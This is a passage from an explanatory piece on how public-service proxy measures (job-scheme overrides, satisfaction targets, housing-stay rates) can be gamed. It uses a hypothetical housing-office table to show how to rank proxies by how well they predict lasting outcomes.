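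But staff can also use overrides to pass over difficult clients, and managers can detect this only if staff record their reasons. In 72,000 Restart cases the record gave only "other reason", without details. An office that records its overrides can later compare the outcomes of people whom staff sent elsewhere with those of similar people who followed the recommendation. The comparison will be imperfect, because staff may have known something that isn't in the file.

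### Whether each repair only adds another proxy

One objection is that all this replaces one proxy with several. A year in the same home is a proxy for fit, 416 hours of pay for a lasting job, and a satisfaction score for good service. Restart shows how easily a check can become a target. In October 2022, the department decided to work with contractors towards an average satisfaction score of 7 out of 10. This gave contractors a reason to raise the score whether or not the service improved.

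The objection is correct, but some proxies are still better than others, and an organisation can rank them by how well they predict impact. Suppose the housing office has tested four changes against random comparison groups. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to three measures.

| Change | Moved in within a week | Still there after three months | Still there after a year |
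|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter application form | +6 | +1 | 0 |
| Visit to the flat before the move | −5 | +4 | +5 |
| Loan for the deposit | +3 | +3 | +4 |
| Weekly target for each caseworker | +8 | −2 | −3 |

Across the four changes, the effect on quick moves correlates at −0.87 with the effect on year-long stays, while the effect on three-month stays correlates at 0.99. The office would do far better to steer by three-month stays, although neither measure is the goal itself. Economists tested the American job-training measures in much the same way and found none of them very useful.

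Four changes are too few to trust a correlation, and estimates of real effects would have large errors. The best proxy also depends on the size of the experiment. Sigerson and colleagues explain that a large experiment can use a measure that tracks the goal closely but responds weakly, whereas in a small one that weak response may be hard to distinguish from noise. Someone still has to choose the outcome used to rank the measures. If the office ranks them by how well they track year-long stays, a family that stays in a damp flat because it cannot leave will count as a success.

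A ranking can also go out of date. If the office starts paying caseworkers for three-month stays, some may persuade unhappy families to stay until the payment is due. The number of three-month stays would then rise without more families completing a year, and the office would find out only by running the comparison again.
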